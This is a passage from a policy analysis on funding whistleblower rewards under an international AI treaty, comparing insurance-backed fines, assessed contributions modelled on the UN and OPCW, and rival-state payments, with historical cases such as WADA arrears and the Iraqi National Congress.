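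Under an AI agreement, a member state's court would fine the firm, and the insurer would pay if the firm did not. The informant would receive her share, and the rest could go into the reward fund. Premiums would depend on how likely the insurer thought a breach was. To cover a fine of $67 million, an insurer would need $67,000 a year if it put the annual chance of a breach at 0.1%, and $3.35 million a year if it put the chance at 5%.

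Extinction Bounties' *The Forward* predicts that insurers would investigate clients and offer lower premiums to those that share access logs or accept live monitoring. Honest firms would have good reason to agree, so firms that refused would be more likely to have something to hide, and their premiums would rise further. According to Extinction Bounties' *But Who Would Insure a Criminal?*, bounty hunters would take notice if an insurer dropped a client. A treaty body could also use premiums and cancellations as signals if the implementing law made insurers report them. The first premiums would be little more than guesses, though, because insurers would have no record of past breaches.

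*The Forward* cites airlines as a precedent, since insurers refuse to cover those that don't meet standards for maintenance and training. But neither an airline nor its insurer wants a crash, whereas a firm that runs a secret cluster does so deliberately. A commenter on Overcoming Bias' *Who Vouches For You?* similarly objects that an insurer loses money if a court convicts its client, so it would rather not keep evidence of the client's crimes and might even help hide them. Hanson's proposal partly addresses this by charging higher fines to people whose contracts give them more privacy.

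### Setting the fine

For AI, Hanson's formula produces fines that no firm or insurer could pay routinely. Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?* values each of 8.2 billion lives at $10 million. On that basis, a one in a million chance of human extinction does $82 billion of expected harm, and dividing by the chance of detection makes the fine even larger.

The site suggests much smaller fines that courts could impose repeatedly, perhaps $1 million per person per day. It argues that talented researchers have too many other good careers to risk these fines. A single fine of $1 million would not fund a $20 million reward, but a project with 100 people would owe $100 million after one day. Daily fines would also give an informant paid a percentage more reason to delay her report.

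### Offenders who report themselves and informants who stay silent

An offender who pays her own fine and collects the bounty for reporting herself gains nothing, but she can profit if insurance covers the fine. Suppose an engineer sets up a banned training run and confesses. If her insurer pays the $67 million fine and she collects a $20 million reward, she is $20 million better off.

Extinction Bounties' *What About Turning Yourself In?* argues that an offender could profit from reporting herself only once, because she would then have a record, her premiums would soar, and no firm in the industry could afford to employ her. That is a weak deterrent when a $20 million payout is more than 15 years of average pay at Anthropic. The site also describes a mole who joins a dangerous project to expose it, but concedes that outsiders would struggle to tell her from an opportunist.

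Hanson's better answer is to pay no bounty to people who turn themselves in, but to lower their fines because they saved others the work of catching them. An offender could still ask a friend to report her and split the bounty with her, as in the staged breaches described earlier. The insurer would have to recover the fine from her, which brings back the problem of violators who can't pay.

Informants could also sell their silence. Extinction Bounties' *The Catches* gives the example of a laboratory that faces a $50 million fine, of which the informant would receive $10 million. If the laboratory pays her $15 million to keep quiet, both gain. Hanson points out that such deals are risky for the laboratory, because another informant may have the same evidence and the first can keep demanding more. He would still prohibit them, along with most contact between bounty hunters and insurers, where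 the fine is more than about three times the bounty. A bounty of 30% of the fine falls just inside that range.

Under the ban, a bounty hunter who saw a crime coming could no longer sell a warning to the insurer, so she might let it happen and then claim the bounty. An AI agreement should therefore also reward people who report preparations for a breach.

### Breaches that insurers would not cover

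Liability insurance normally excludes harm the policyholder causes on purpose, and many legal systems do not allow insurance against criminal fines. Extinction Bounties accepts that insurers would not want to protect criminals. It expects them to cover honest clients against false accusations and rare accidents, and to charge everyone else premiums they can't afford. That might deter firms from cheating, but it would not fund rewards, because a firm that planned a secret training run would have no valid cover from which to pay its informant.

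The solution is to use a guarantee instead of ordinary insurance. In *Who Vouches For You?*, Hanson compares the insurer to someone who vouches for a stranger and must pay if the stranger doesn't. A guarantor would pay the fine even for a deliberate breach, then try to recover the money from the client. The guarantor would probably ask for collateral, so for a new or risky firm the guarantee would work much like a deposit.

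Such guarantees would also have to cover far larger losses than today's policies. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), insurance brokers expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI harms seen so far, but this expectation does not extend to catastrophic risks. Insurers could also quickly exclude AI from their policies. A guarantee for a fixed fine is easier to price than cover for a catastrophe because the insurer knows the most it can lose.

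Hanson would make insurance compulsory and punish people who went without it. Extinction Bounties leaves this question open. It says prison is an adequate alternative for offenders who run out of money (see *What if someone cannot pay an extinction bounty they are guilty for?*). Prison may deter researchers, but it doesn't raise money for the reward. A treaty that relied on insurance would have to require firms to prove they were insured before they could buy chips or rent large amounts of computing power.

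### Governments and worldwide enforcement by one state

Deposits, levies and insurance don't work for a secret government project. A government could order an insurer on its territory not to pay, and a foreign insurer could not inspect the project to set a premium. If the law required individual scientists to be insured, their government could pay the premiums and refund any fine, just as it could for a laboratory.

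Extinction Bounties' *Making It Global* proposes a treaty under which every member imposes the same fines or, failing that, a coalition of countries such as the United States, Japan and the members of the European Union. If neither is possible, it suggests that one superpower enforce the system worldwide. The United States could fine violators who do business with Americans, wherever the banned work takes place, and pay whoever reports them. It already applies its laws on bribery and export controls to conduct abroad.

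This could work against private firms that want American customers, chips or bank accounts, as it does against foreign shipping companies. Extinction Bounties also says such enforcement would be very unlikely to cause armed conflict, because it would affect only a few thousand leading AI researchers.

The number of researchers is a poor measure of the danger, because a foreign government that considered its AI laboratory essential to national security could treat an American bounty on the staff as an attack on the state. Patell and Guest warn that rivals might even consider preventive war if they believed the United States was about to gain a decisive lead. Worldwide enforcement by Washington could strengthen that belief, since American courts would be stopping foreign projects while nobody outside the United States could stop an American one. An informant who exposed a secret American government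 project would also have to seek her reward from the government she had accused.

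## Charging member states through assessed contributions

If all the member states pay for rewards together, an informant does not have to seek her money from the government she has accused. States usually share the costs of an international organisation through assessed contributions, and the draft by Scher and colleagues would fund its treaty body that way. The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026) explains that an assessed contribution, unlike a donation, is a legal obligation that a state accepts when it joins.

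### How the UN scale works

Most international organisations start from the UN's scale of assessments, which the General Assembly revises every three years. The calculation begins with each state's share of the world's gross national income, using both three-year and six-year averages. States with heavy foreign debts get a reduction. States whose income per person is below the world average also get one, equal to 80% of the percentage by which they fall short, so a country at half the average has 40% taken off the income used in the calculation. Richer states pay more to make up the difference.

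The scale then applies the limits set out in the United Nations' *Committee on Contributions*. No state pays less than 0.001% of the budget or more than 22%, and none of the least developed countries pays more than 0.01%. Only the United States pays the 22% maximum. China's share for 2025 to 2027 rose by 4.75 percentage points to 20.004%, passing 20% for the first time, according to The Japan Times (2024).

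The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty banning those weapons, adjusts the UN scale for its own membership. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined, so the members cover their share. States at the scale's ceiling or floor keep the same rate, and the rest pay about 1% more than their UN rate. Under the OPCW's *Scale of Assessments for 2026* (2025), the United States owes 22%, or €17.6 million, and China owes 20.208%, or €16.2 million. The smallest contributors owe €800 each.

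The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, also starts from the UN scale. But it has long charged poorer members less for inspections, which raises richer members' bills. The United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget.

### How large the rewards would look in a treaty budget

The $100 million reserve and the average cost of $10 million a year are illustrative, but comparing them with the budgets of real organisations shows roughly how large they are.

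| Organisation | Yearly budget | $100 million reserve as a share | $10 million a year as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN regular budget, 2026 | $3.45 billion | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| IAEA regular budget | Over €400 million | About a fifth | About 2% |
| OPCW, 2026 | €82.9 million (about $91 million) | 110% | 11% |

An AI treaty body would probably be closer in size to the OPCW than to the UN. The reserve would cost such a body more than all its other work for a year. Even the average yearly cost would be more than a quarter of the €33.2 million that the OPCW (2025) set aside for verification in 2026. Finance ministries would notice sums of that size, although the sums are tiny compared with what the largest members spend on AI.

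If the agreement had the same members as the UN and used the UN's current percentages, the two largest contributors to the reserve would be the United States, at $22 million, and China, at $20 million. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, however, these two states would at first split the whole cost. If they split it in proportion to their UN shares, the United States would pay 52.4% and China 47.6%.

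| | Reserve, all UN members pay | Yearly cost, all UN members pay | Reserve, only the US and China pay | Yearly cost, only the US and China pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US share | $22.0 million | $2.2 million | $52.4 million | $5.2 million |
| Chinese share | $20.0 million | $2.0 million | $47.6 million | $4.8 million |
| Left if the US withholds | $78.0 million | $7.8 million | $47.6 million | $4.8 million |
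| Left if China withholds | $80.0 million | $8.0 million | $52.4 million | $5.2 million |
| Left if both withhold | $58.0 million | $5.8 million | Nothing | Nothing |

At $20 million per reward, a reserve without the American share could pay for three rewards instead of five. On the earlier assumptions, its chance of lasting five years without new money would fall from 96% to 76%. Without China's share, it could pay for four rewards (though it would be $4,000 short), and the chance would be 89%. If neither country paid, it could pay for two, and the chance would be 54%. With universal membership, the fund could therefore keep operating if either large payer stopped contributing, but with little margin. If the fund had only two payers, losing one would leave enough for two rewards at most.

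### The case for charging every member

Assessed contributions, like a chip levy, provide money whether or not anyone has cheated, and they can fund rewards for reports about governments as well as firms. They differ from a levy by putting the cost on the states that benefit when others keep the agreement.

For most states the bill would be small. A member assessed at the minimum rate would owe $1,000 towards the reserve and then $100 a year. Britain, assessed at 3.991%, would owe about $4 million and then about $400,000 a year.

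Proposals for an international body to reward informants go back to Cold War disarmament plans. In *World Peace Through World Law* (1958), the American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn proposed rewriting the UN Charter so that UN inspectors could supervise complete disarmament. *Societal Verification* (Rotblat 1993) quotes a clause from their proposal that would require anyone who knew of a violation to report it. The General Assembly would make rules on rewards for informants and asylum for them and their families. The clause doesn't specify an amount or a source of money.

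The plan's general revenue system was much stronger than today's UN dues. The Assembly would have divided the budget, capped at 2% of world output, among nations largely according to their national product. Each nation would have assigned some of its taxes to the UN, collected them through its own tax offices and passed on the proceeds. At today's output, the cap would be more than $2 trillion a year. Clark and Sohn wanted so much because their UN would also have had a standing military force.

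A reward fund would need much less money, but it could use the same method. If a state assigned the fund a fixed share of its customs revenue from AI chips, parliament would not have to vote on the money every year. But the state's own officials would still collect the tax, and its government could order them to withhold the fund's share.

In 1961 Leo Szilard, another physicist, proposed charging the accused government instead. By Rotblat's account, that government would pay the informant $1 million tax-free and get the money back if the information later proved false. The sum would be roughly $11 million today, a little over half the standard reward. This would spare the other members the cost, but it would depend on a government that had just hidden a weapons programme paying promptly for its own exposure. Rotblat accepted that informants should recover their expenses, but worried that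 larger rewards might encourage false reports.

### Unpaid dues in 2025 and 2026

The legal duty to pay has not kept the UN solvent. On 30 September 2025, 57 states still owed $1.87 billion of the year's roughly $3.5 billion in dues, and the United States owed $1.5 billion of that, according to the United Nations' *With Member States Still Owing $1.87 Billion in Mandatory Contributions*. The UN had already borrowed everything in its Working Capital Fund, the cash reserve it uses while waiting for payments. In January 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

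The UN's finances improved only late in 2026. JURIST's *HRW report says UN funding crisis from unpaid dues puts human rights* (2026) reports that 120 of the 193 members had paid the year's dues in full by 13 July, 65 of them at least 30 days late. The United States paid $725 million in September, but PTI's *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026) reports that $1.46 billion in regular-budget dues was still unpaid in October. An Indian diplomat said one state owed more than 90% of that amount. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States owed $1.31 billion for the regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping on 30 September.

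China generally pays in full but late. It paid its 2025 dues on 29 October that year, according to Global Issues' *UN chief warns unpaid dues near $1.6 billion, as budget cuts deepen* (2025). IANS's *India urges all members to pay UN dues on time* (2026) reports that the 2026 payment arrived in September, just before world leaders met in New York. JURIST attributes the delays largely to a wish for control over UN issues. A reward fund could easily wait eight months for one member's money if its reserve were full, but not if it relied on each year's contributions to pay that year's informants.

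The OPCW is a closer parallel to an AI treaty body, because its main job is to check whether states are keeping an arms agreement. In November 2026 its director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that it was missing a quarter of its annual budget, largely because of unpaid American dues, and might have to pause work on destroying banned munitions in Syria (Deutsch, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, 2026). Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, put the shortfall at about €20 million and reported that Dallafior had told every branch of the secretariat to suspend operations from 1 December (*禁止化學武器組織總幹事：財務陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暫停部分工作*, 2026). The American contribution for 2026 was €17.6 million, so one member's refusal to pay could account for nearly nine-tenths of the gap.

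The CTBTO, the organisation that monitors the ban on nuclear tests, has a similar problem with unpaid dues. Its *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) listed 95 states as fully paid up on 23 August. Neither the United States nor Russia was among them, and China had paid only part of its dues.

### Why states do not pay

The remedy for arrears has to depend on why a state hasn't paid. Some states can't afford their dues, or have governments too disrupted by war or crisis to send the money. The OPCW lists 32 members in arrears and offers them payment plans. But most poor members owe so little that their missed payments would barely affect a reward fund. If 50 states assessed at the minimum rate all failed to pay, a $100 million reserve would lose $50,000.

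The United States can afford its dues. Speaking for the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, Uruguay's representative said that one member owed a disproportionate share "despite having the capacity to pay" (United Nations). Some of the American debt comes from domestic budget rules rather than a dispute. An older report in the same Congressional Research Service series, also called *United Nations Issues*, traces the American practice of paying some dues a year late to withholdings under President Reagan. A 1994 law caps American payments at 25% of the peacekeeping budget, but the UN charges 26.15%. On a budget of $5.4 billion, that difference adds about $62 million a year to the debt.

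General hostility to international organisations is a more serious cause. In January 2026 President Trump ordered American agencies to stop taking part in or funding 66 of them, including 31 UN bodies, and the United States left the World Health Organization the same month. A US government that rejects international organisations in general would probably also refuse to fund one that pays people to report on American laboratories.

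An agency can lose funding even when the US government considers it useful. *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) notes that the State Department had identified the two agencies whose funding was reportedly limited as directly advancing American national security. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) describes a halt in American funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

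Governments also withhold dues to punish a decision or force a change. Some American policymakers openly favour doing this. Brett Schaefer of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, titled his April 2026 testimony to a House subcommittee *Leveraging US Funding and Influence for Reform in the United Nations*.

In the case most relevant to rewards, the United States withheld its 2024 dues to the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), about $3.6 million or roughly 6% of the agency's budget. The dispute concerned 23 Chinese swimmers who had tested positive in early 2021 for trimetazidine, a banned heart drug. China's anti-doping agency blamed contamination in a hotel kitchen and did not punish them, and WADA accepted the explanation. When journalists revealed the tests in 2024, American officials accused WADA of failing to enforce its own rules and demanded an independent audit. A Swiss prosecutor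 whom WADA had appointed found no favouritism towards China, but the United States still withheld its dues and lost its place on the agency's executive committee as a result.

The Biden administration, which was not generally hostile to international organisations, made that decision. The United States withheld the money because it thought WADA had been too lenient with another country, not because WADA had investigated Americans. An AI treaty body could therefore lose money whichever way it ruled. China might stop paying if the body rewarded someone who had reported a Chinese laboratory, and the United States might stop paying if the body rejected her claim for lack of evidence.

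### Yearly budgets and rare payments

Treaty bodies usually budget one or two years at a time and return what they don't spend. This works for salaries and inspections, which cost about the same every year, but not for a reward fund that may pay nothing for two years and then owe $40 million within a month.

Until recently the UN followed an especially harmful version of this rule. At the end of each budget period it had to credit unspent money to its members, including those in arrears, even if some of that money had never arrived because members hadn't paid. Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026) reports that the General Assembly changed the rule on 30 June 2026 for a four-year trial, so that the UN returns only money it has. Without the change, it would have had to return $420 million from the regular budget in January 2027.

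Suppose a reward fund followed the old rule and charged its members $100 million, the United States withheld its $22 million share, and no informant earned a reward that year. The fund would hold $78 million but have to credit members with $100 million, including $22 million to the United States for money it never paid. It would end the year with no reserve and a $22 million shortfall.

Late payments cause trouble even without such a rule. The OPCW says that most of its "cash surplus" has historically been dues that arrived too late to spend in the year they were meant for. Members did not decide what to do with the 2023 surplus of €3.4 million until November 2025, which would have been too long a wait for an informant who had lost her job in 2023.

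Asking members for money only when someone earned a reward would alert the accused government, just as a sudden levy would alert firms.

### When the largest payer is the accused

The states that pay most under the UN scale are also those most able to build a secret frontier AI project. Once accused, such a state could withhold much more than its share of the reward. Suppose the treaty body had an annual budget the size of the OPCW's, about $91 million, and the United States paid 22% of it. If the body paid $20 million to someone who exposed a violation at an American laboratory, the United States could respond by withholding its annual contribution, also about $20 million. A three-year dispute would cost the treaty body about $60 million, three times the reward.

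The head of the treaty body would know this before deciding whether to pay, even if no government made a threat. She could reject a claim for weak evidence or delay it for more checks, and the informant could hardly prove that money was the reason. Engineers on a secret American project could work this out too, and they would lower their estimate of the chance of being paid. If that estimate fell from 0.25 to 0.1, the break-even reward in the earlier example would rise from $20 million to $50 million.

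Arrears at the UN and the OPCW don't show how often an accused state would retaliate by withholding its contributions, because neither organisation pays people for information about its members. The nearest case is the United States withholding its dues from WADA, but the sum was small and the United States was not the state under suspicion. The OPCW's crisis shows how much damage one large member can do by not paying.

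### Paying the reserve at the start

The best protection is to collect the whole reserve when states join. The United States would then pay its $22 million before the treaty body had received any report about an American laboratory. The agreement would also have to rule out refunds for states that leave. Unlike the refundable deposits described earlier, this money would not be returned for good behaviour.

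Paying in instalments would be much riskier. If members contributed $20 million a year for five years, the fund could pay only one reward in its first year. At the assumed rate of one reward every two years, there is a 9% chance that two or more would fall due in that year. If the United States withheld its first instalment, the fund would have $15.6 million, which is too little for even one reward, and there is a 39% chance that at least one would fall due that year.

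If the United States and China both stopped contributing, the fund would lose $4.2 million a year. A full reserve would earn $4 million a year in interest, nearly enough to cover the loss. The interest would shrink as the fund paid rewards, but a dispute over dues would take years to exhaust the reserve.

Members could also plan for both large payers to default. To be sure of $100 million from the rest, they would have to charge about $172 million in total, which would raise Britain's bill from $4 million to $6.9 million. That is affordable, but the other members might resent paying extra because the two richest states were unreliable. Members could agree to return the excess once everyone had paid, but only from cash the fund had received.

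Founding capital is less useful if the agreement starts with two members, because each would have to pay about $50 million into a fund whose main purpose was to expose breaches by it or its rival. They might agree if both paid on the same day, and the cash could be supplemented with callable pledges, which are binding promises to pay on demand.

### Taking away votes

Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a state loses its vote in the General Assembly once its arrears equal its dues for the previous two years, unless it fell behind for reasons beyond its control. The OPCW and the IAEA have similar rules. The UN threshold is generous. At current rates, the United States owes roughly $2.2 billion a year for the regular and peacekeeping budgets, so it can fall about $4.3 billion behind before it loses its vote. Its debt on 30 September 2026 was $4.26 billion. The comparison is rough because the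 two budgets cover different periods, but it suggests that the September payment left the United States close to that threshold.

Losing a vote has not always been enough to make the United States pay. It stopped paying UNESCO, the UN's cultural and educational agency, in 2011 after UNESCO admitted Palestine, because American laws bar funding for any UN body that does so. It lost its UNESCO vote in 2013 and left at the end of 2018, owing more than $600 million. It rejoined and began to repay the debt only in 2023, then announced in July 2025 that it would leave again. If it lost its vote in the UN General Assembly, it would still have its veto in the Security Council.

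In a two-member Executive Council, the penalty would be far stronger and would give both states good reason to pay on time. If the United States fell behind and lost its vote, China could run the agreement alone, including deciding which sites to inspect and whether to approve American projects. But neither state is likely to sign a treaty under which a budget dispute in its legislature could give its rival that power. A more plausible penalty would suspend a state's vote only on the reward fund's rules and on individual payments. The treaty should exclude a state accused of a breach from decisions on individual payments, whether or not it has paid its contributions.

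The treaty could link payment by smaller members to something they want, such as permission to import AI chips. That would work less well on the countries that design or manufacture the chips.

### A separate account

A separate account would keep a large reward from reducing the inspectors' budget and would let unspent money stay in the fund. The OPCW has two such accounts, one for cybersecurity and physical security and one for its work in Syria. Members exempted both from the usual rules on unspent money, so balances carry over from one budget period to the next. For 2026, they put €1.75 million into the first and about €440,000 into the second, all from the late-payment surplus for 2023.

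A reward fund could also use late payments as a supplement. At €3.4 million a year, they would take about 27 years to reach $100 million.

The OPCW's members must approve any new money for the Syria account, and they stated in their decision that it sets no precedent. A reward fund that needed approval each time it was topped up would face the same political pressure as an ordinary yearly budget. The treaty itself should set the target balance and require members to restore it automatically after each reward.

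A separate budget line for rewards also makes it easy for governments to withhold that money. For decades, the US Congress has withheld the American share of funding for particular UN programmes it dislikes, including some that support Palestinian rights. It could do the same to a line marked "rewards for informants". To make that harder, the treaty body could send each member a single bill and divide every payment proportionally across all its work. A member that withheld 2% of its bill to avoid paying for rewards would then reduce its contribution to the reward fund by only 2%. It could still refuse the whole bill, but it would then also be refusing to pay for inspections of its rivals.

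### Voluntary contributions

States that distrust compulsory dues might still give voluntarily. Nearly three-quarters of the UN's funding is voluntary, according to Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026). Devex's *US funding pledge insufficient to avert UN financial woes* reported that the Trump administration pledged $2 billion for UN humanitarian relief in 2026 while Guterres was warning of collapse over unpaid dues. A voluntary fund could start before all members had agreed on a scale of dues, and five or six committed states could fill a $100 million reserve.

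When contributions are voluntary, each state benefits from the fund whether or not it gives. Suppose, for illustration, that every dollar in the fund prevents $3 of harm, spread among members in proportion to their shares of the UN budget. Britain would get back about 12 cents for each dollar it gave, and the United States 66 cents. Both would be better off if everyone paid, but each would do better still if only the others paid. States still sometimes give for reasons of reputation or principle. The OPCW expects voluntary contributions to pay for most of its Syria work, but when members set up the special account in 2025, they also planned to review whether the regular budget would have to contribute more.

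Donors can also attach conditions. Human Rights Watch finds that governments increasingly earmark their gifts to the UN for particular activities. A donor to a reward fund might pay only for reports about one country, and that country would then have reason to treat the treaty body as an arm of the donor's intelligence service. The treaty body should accept only gifts that it can spend on reports about any state, including the donor. Under that rule, some governments would probably keep their money and pay informants themselves.

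## When rival states pay for the information

A rival-funded reward is one that a state pays for information about another state's breach. The paying state doesn't need a fine, a scale of dues or another state's vote to fund it. If the United States suspected China of running a secret training project, it could offer an engineer there $20 million from its intelligence budget and pay her as soon as its analysts believed her. China could make the same offer to an American engineer.

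### Why a rival would pay

The state most threatened by a secret project would gain the most from learning about it. Suppose a government expects an undetected project to do it $100 billion of harm, and an informant's report would raise its chance of stopping the project in time by one percentage point. The report would be worth $1 billion to that government, or 50 times the standard reward of $20 million. These figures are illustrative, but the report would still be worth the standard reward if the expected harm were only $2 billion.

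A rival state can also pay when the treaty body can't. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, an accused member of the Executive Council could block the finding that a reward might depend on, but it couldn't veto a rival's payment. If a rival's offer raised the engineer's chance of payment from 0.25 to 0.5, her break-even reward would fall from $20 million to $10 million.

She may also prefer to keep her report away from the treaty body. Article X of the draft requires the Technical Body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. Another clause requires it to protect informants' identities, but the contents of a report can reveal who wrote it. If only 20 people knew about a hidden site, Beijing could probably work out who had described it. An engineer who went straight to Washington would avoid that risk, and the draft would still protect her because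 it defines whistleblowers to include anyone who informs "the coalition or a Party".

### The charge of disloyalty

Scher and colleagues warn that people may see compensation as "paying citizens to defect on their own countries". This concern applies to any payment to informants, but it is most serious when the money comes from a rival state.

An engineer who reports a hidden cluster usually has to describe other things too, such as who guards the building and what else goes on there. *Arms Control Procedure* (Portnoy, 1971), a law-journal note on asking citizens to report arms violations, points out that both the United States and the Soviet Union had severe penalties for revealing national security information. Foreign money makes it easier to prosecute the engineer for revealing such information, because it suggests a motive other than conscience and leaves a record of dealings with another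 government. The prosecutor may never have to discuss whether the breach was real.

That risk can cancel the advantage of quicker payment. If a treason charge made the engineer certain to lose her career, q would double from 0.5 to 1. Even with a 0.5 chance of payment, her break-even reward would return to $20 million, not counting any compensation for the risk of prison.

The same framing makes a government less willing to sign. Its leaders would have to defend a treaty that let their main rival offer money to engineers in their most sensitive laboratories. Their security services would probably respond by watching AI staff more closely and restricting their travel, which would also hinder reports to the treaty body.

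The best reply is that a payment is not a betrayal if the informant's own government has agreed to it. Szilard (1961), in *On Disarmament*, a paper for a Pugwash meeting of scientists, suggested that America might let other nations employ American citizens as plainclothes inspectors, who would carry a badge, look for secret violations and be immune from arrest. Szilard argued that these inspectors, unlike spies, would also serve their own country, by convincing other nations that America was keeping its word. To guard against subversion, they would register with an International Control Commission, which would give the US government a few randomly chosen names each year. The FBI could then watch those people to check that they were looking only for violations.

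Szilard imagined a world so thoroughly disarmed that America had no military secrets left. An AI agreement would leave armies and companies with plenty of secrets, so governments would find his inspectors harder to accept.

Leaving rival-funded rewards out of the treaty wouldn't stop governments from paying informants secretly. The United States has long had a legal way to admit useful defectors, up to 100 a year with their immediate families under the CIA Act of 1949, as Scher and colleagues note. The draft's ban on interfering with other states' monitoring wouldn't clearly protect secret recruitment, because it covers "national technical means", which the commentary describes as satellite imagery, signals collection and other remote sensing.

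### Accusers who invent breaches

People who are paid for accusations may invent them or exaggerate small breaches. One well-documented case is the Iraqi National Congress (INC), a coalition of exiles that wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein and received American money before the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

The State Department gave the INC's support foundation nearly $33 million between March 2000 and September 2003, according to GAO's *State Department* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors. Much of this paid for things unrelated to intelligence, including offices, a newspaper and a television station that received about $10 million. The grants also funded a programme to collect information on Iraq. The State Department questioned whether the programme was useful and whether the department should be paying for it, and in May 2002 it decided to stop funding it.

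The Pentagon took over the programme. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the United States Government's Relationship with the Iraqi National Congress* found that senior officials did not want to lose one of their few sources on Iraq when war was possible. From the summer of 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency paid the group about $4 million a year, according to Democracy Now!'s *U.S. Cuts Funding to Iraqi Exiles in INC* (2004). The payments ended in 2004. By then, internal government reviews had found much of the information "useless, misleading or even fabricated", according to a press report that Rampton quotes.

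The Senate's intelligence committee reached a similar conclusion in 2006. *Senate Intel Panel Releases Two Iraq Reports* (Kerr) reports that two INC-linked sources contributed to the main American intelligence estimate of October 2002. One described a new building that supposedly belonged to a revived nuclear weapons programme. Investigators later found no sign of nuclear work there, and the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency came to believe that the source had never visited it. The other source gave false information that supported the claim that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons.

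According to *Intelligence Committee Phase II Report* (Rockefeller, 2006), a speech by a Democratic senator on the committee, the committee concluded that the INC had used defectors to pass on false information to influence American policy. The committee also called the July 2002 decision to put the group's renewed funding under Pentagon management ill advised, because the CIA had counterintelligence concerns and the State Department had warned of financial mismanagement.

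This evidence has limits. The CIA's own investigations after the war found that INC sources had only a minimal effect on prewar assessments. The INC also wanted the United States to remove Saddam Hussein, so it had reason to exaggerate even without payment. And it received a monthly subsidy whether or not its information was true, so the case provides little evidence about rewards that depend on confirmation.

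The case is better evidence about the buyer. A government preparing for a possible war kept paying a source that both the CIA and the State Department distrusted. A state that already suspected its rival of running a secret AI project would be tempted to do the same, since fear would make it willing to pay and also bad at judging the information.

A treaty could reduce this danger by allowing payment only after people who don't work for the paying state have confirmed the facts. It could also limit payments to individuals whom investigators have questioned directly, and exclude political groups that supply witnesses. Even then, if one false claim in 20 deceived the investigators, a liar could expect to make $1 million on average from each attempt at a $20 million reward, so the treaty would also need a penalty for lying.

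*Incentivizing and Protecting Informants Prior to Mass Atrocities Such as Genocide* (Jensen, 2006) proposes an international reward fund for insiders who expose plans for mass killing. Under the proposal, malicious claimants would be prosecuted under international law or handed to the government they had falsely accused. Handing them over would be a strong deterrent, but it would also frighten honest informants whose evidence might fall short. For an AI agreement, it would be safer to try liars in the country that had given them asylum.

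### Inspections that serve the accuser

A rival state might pay for a report it knew was weak in order to trigger an inspection. Inspectors searching a laboratory for undeclared chips may also see chip designs, unreleased models or military computers.

The draft by Scher and colleagues already limits this kind of spying. Both the accused state and the state that asked for the inspection must approve the inspectors, who may pass on only information relevant to the agreement. No state has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the Council changes the limit.

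But a cheating state could exploit the limit by planting 20 false leads to innocent sites. It would readily consent to those searches, which could use up the year's inspections before anyone asked to see the right building. Portnoy warned that violators might deliberately send false reports to make the authority less alert. He also feared that ambiguous reports sent in good faith could set off one international crisis after another.

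His remedy was to filter reports in three steps, as the European Commission on Human Rights did with complaints against governments. The Commission had received more than 4,600 complaints since 1953 and rejected about 4,400 without asking the government concerned to comment. It had rejected about 150 more after hearing from the government, which left 53. If an AI treaty body received 1,744 tips in a year, as the CFTC did in fiscal 2024, and rejected them at the same rates, it would send about 77 to the accused governments, and about 20 would remain after those governments replied. About 20 inspections a year would be manageable, but nobody knows whether AI tips would be as easy to dismiss.

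Portnoy's version has a weakness that the human rights procedure lacked. He would send each report to the accused state's adversary, which would compare it with its own intelligence and decide whether to pursue it. He thought this would work because both sides would want the agreement to last, and because satellites and submarine-based missiles had made much military secrecy obsolete. But he conceded that the reports might reveal legitimate military operations, and that an accused state might see an inspection as mere espionage. He therefore wanted citizens' reports to play only a supporting role at first.

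Secrecy is more valuable in AI than it was for missiles that satellites could count, because a rival that learns how a training method works can copy it. The treaty body's own staff should do the first screening. A state whose requests repeatedly led to searches that found nothing could also lose the right to make more requests for the rest of the year.

A rival state that receives good information may keep it secret. Washington, for example, might prefer to watch a Chinese project, steal its results or sabotage it quietly. It might also use the discovery as a reason to start a secret project of its own. The draft sets up an office to receive intelligence from member states but doesn't oblige them to share it, so an informant could be paid in full while the treaty body knows nothing about the breach.

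### Each government pays for its own exposure

Szilard's proposal avoided most of these problems by having each government reward reports of its own breaches. He reasoned that any great power could leave a disarmament treaty whenever it liked, so if America, Russia and China wanted the treaty to last, each would have to convince the others that it wasn't cheating. He doubted that even an almost unlimited number of foreign inspectors could find bombs in Russia if the Soviet government wanted to hide them. Soviet citizens were the people most likely to know about any hidden bombs.

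In America, the president would address the public on television, on radio and in newspapers. He would explain why the country had signed the treaty and warn that secret violations might lead Russia or China to abandon it. He would admit that violations could occur, but describe them as the work of over-zealous agencies that misunderstood America's interests. Citizens, especially scientists and engineers, would have a patriotic duty to look for violations and report them to the International Control Commission.

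Anyone who revealed a major violation would receive $1 million from the President's Contingency Fund, free of income tax. An informant who wanted to live "a life of leisure and luxury" abroad could take their family and the money with them, without currency restrictions.

Under this plan, the informant would be doing what her president had publicly asked her to do, and the officials who had hidden the bomb would be the disloyal ones. Because her own government would also pay her reward, a prosecutor could hardly call her a foreign agent. The government could save face by condemning the agency, paying the informant and remaining in the treaty.

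Szilard thought the system should work well in America but saw two difficulties. First, people would grow tired of looking for hidden bombs if there were none. Second, the Soviet Union could not simply copy the American speech. If its leader announced that subordinate agencies might have hidden weapons against his orders, Soviet citizens "might not know what to make of this", because they would find it hard to believe that any agency would disobey. They might well have suspected a test of loyalty.

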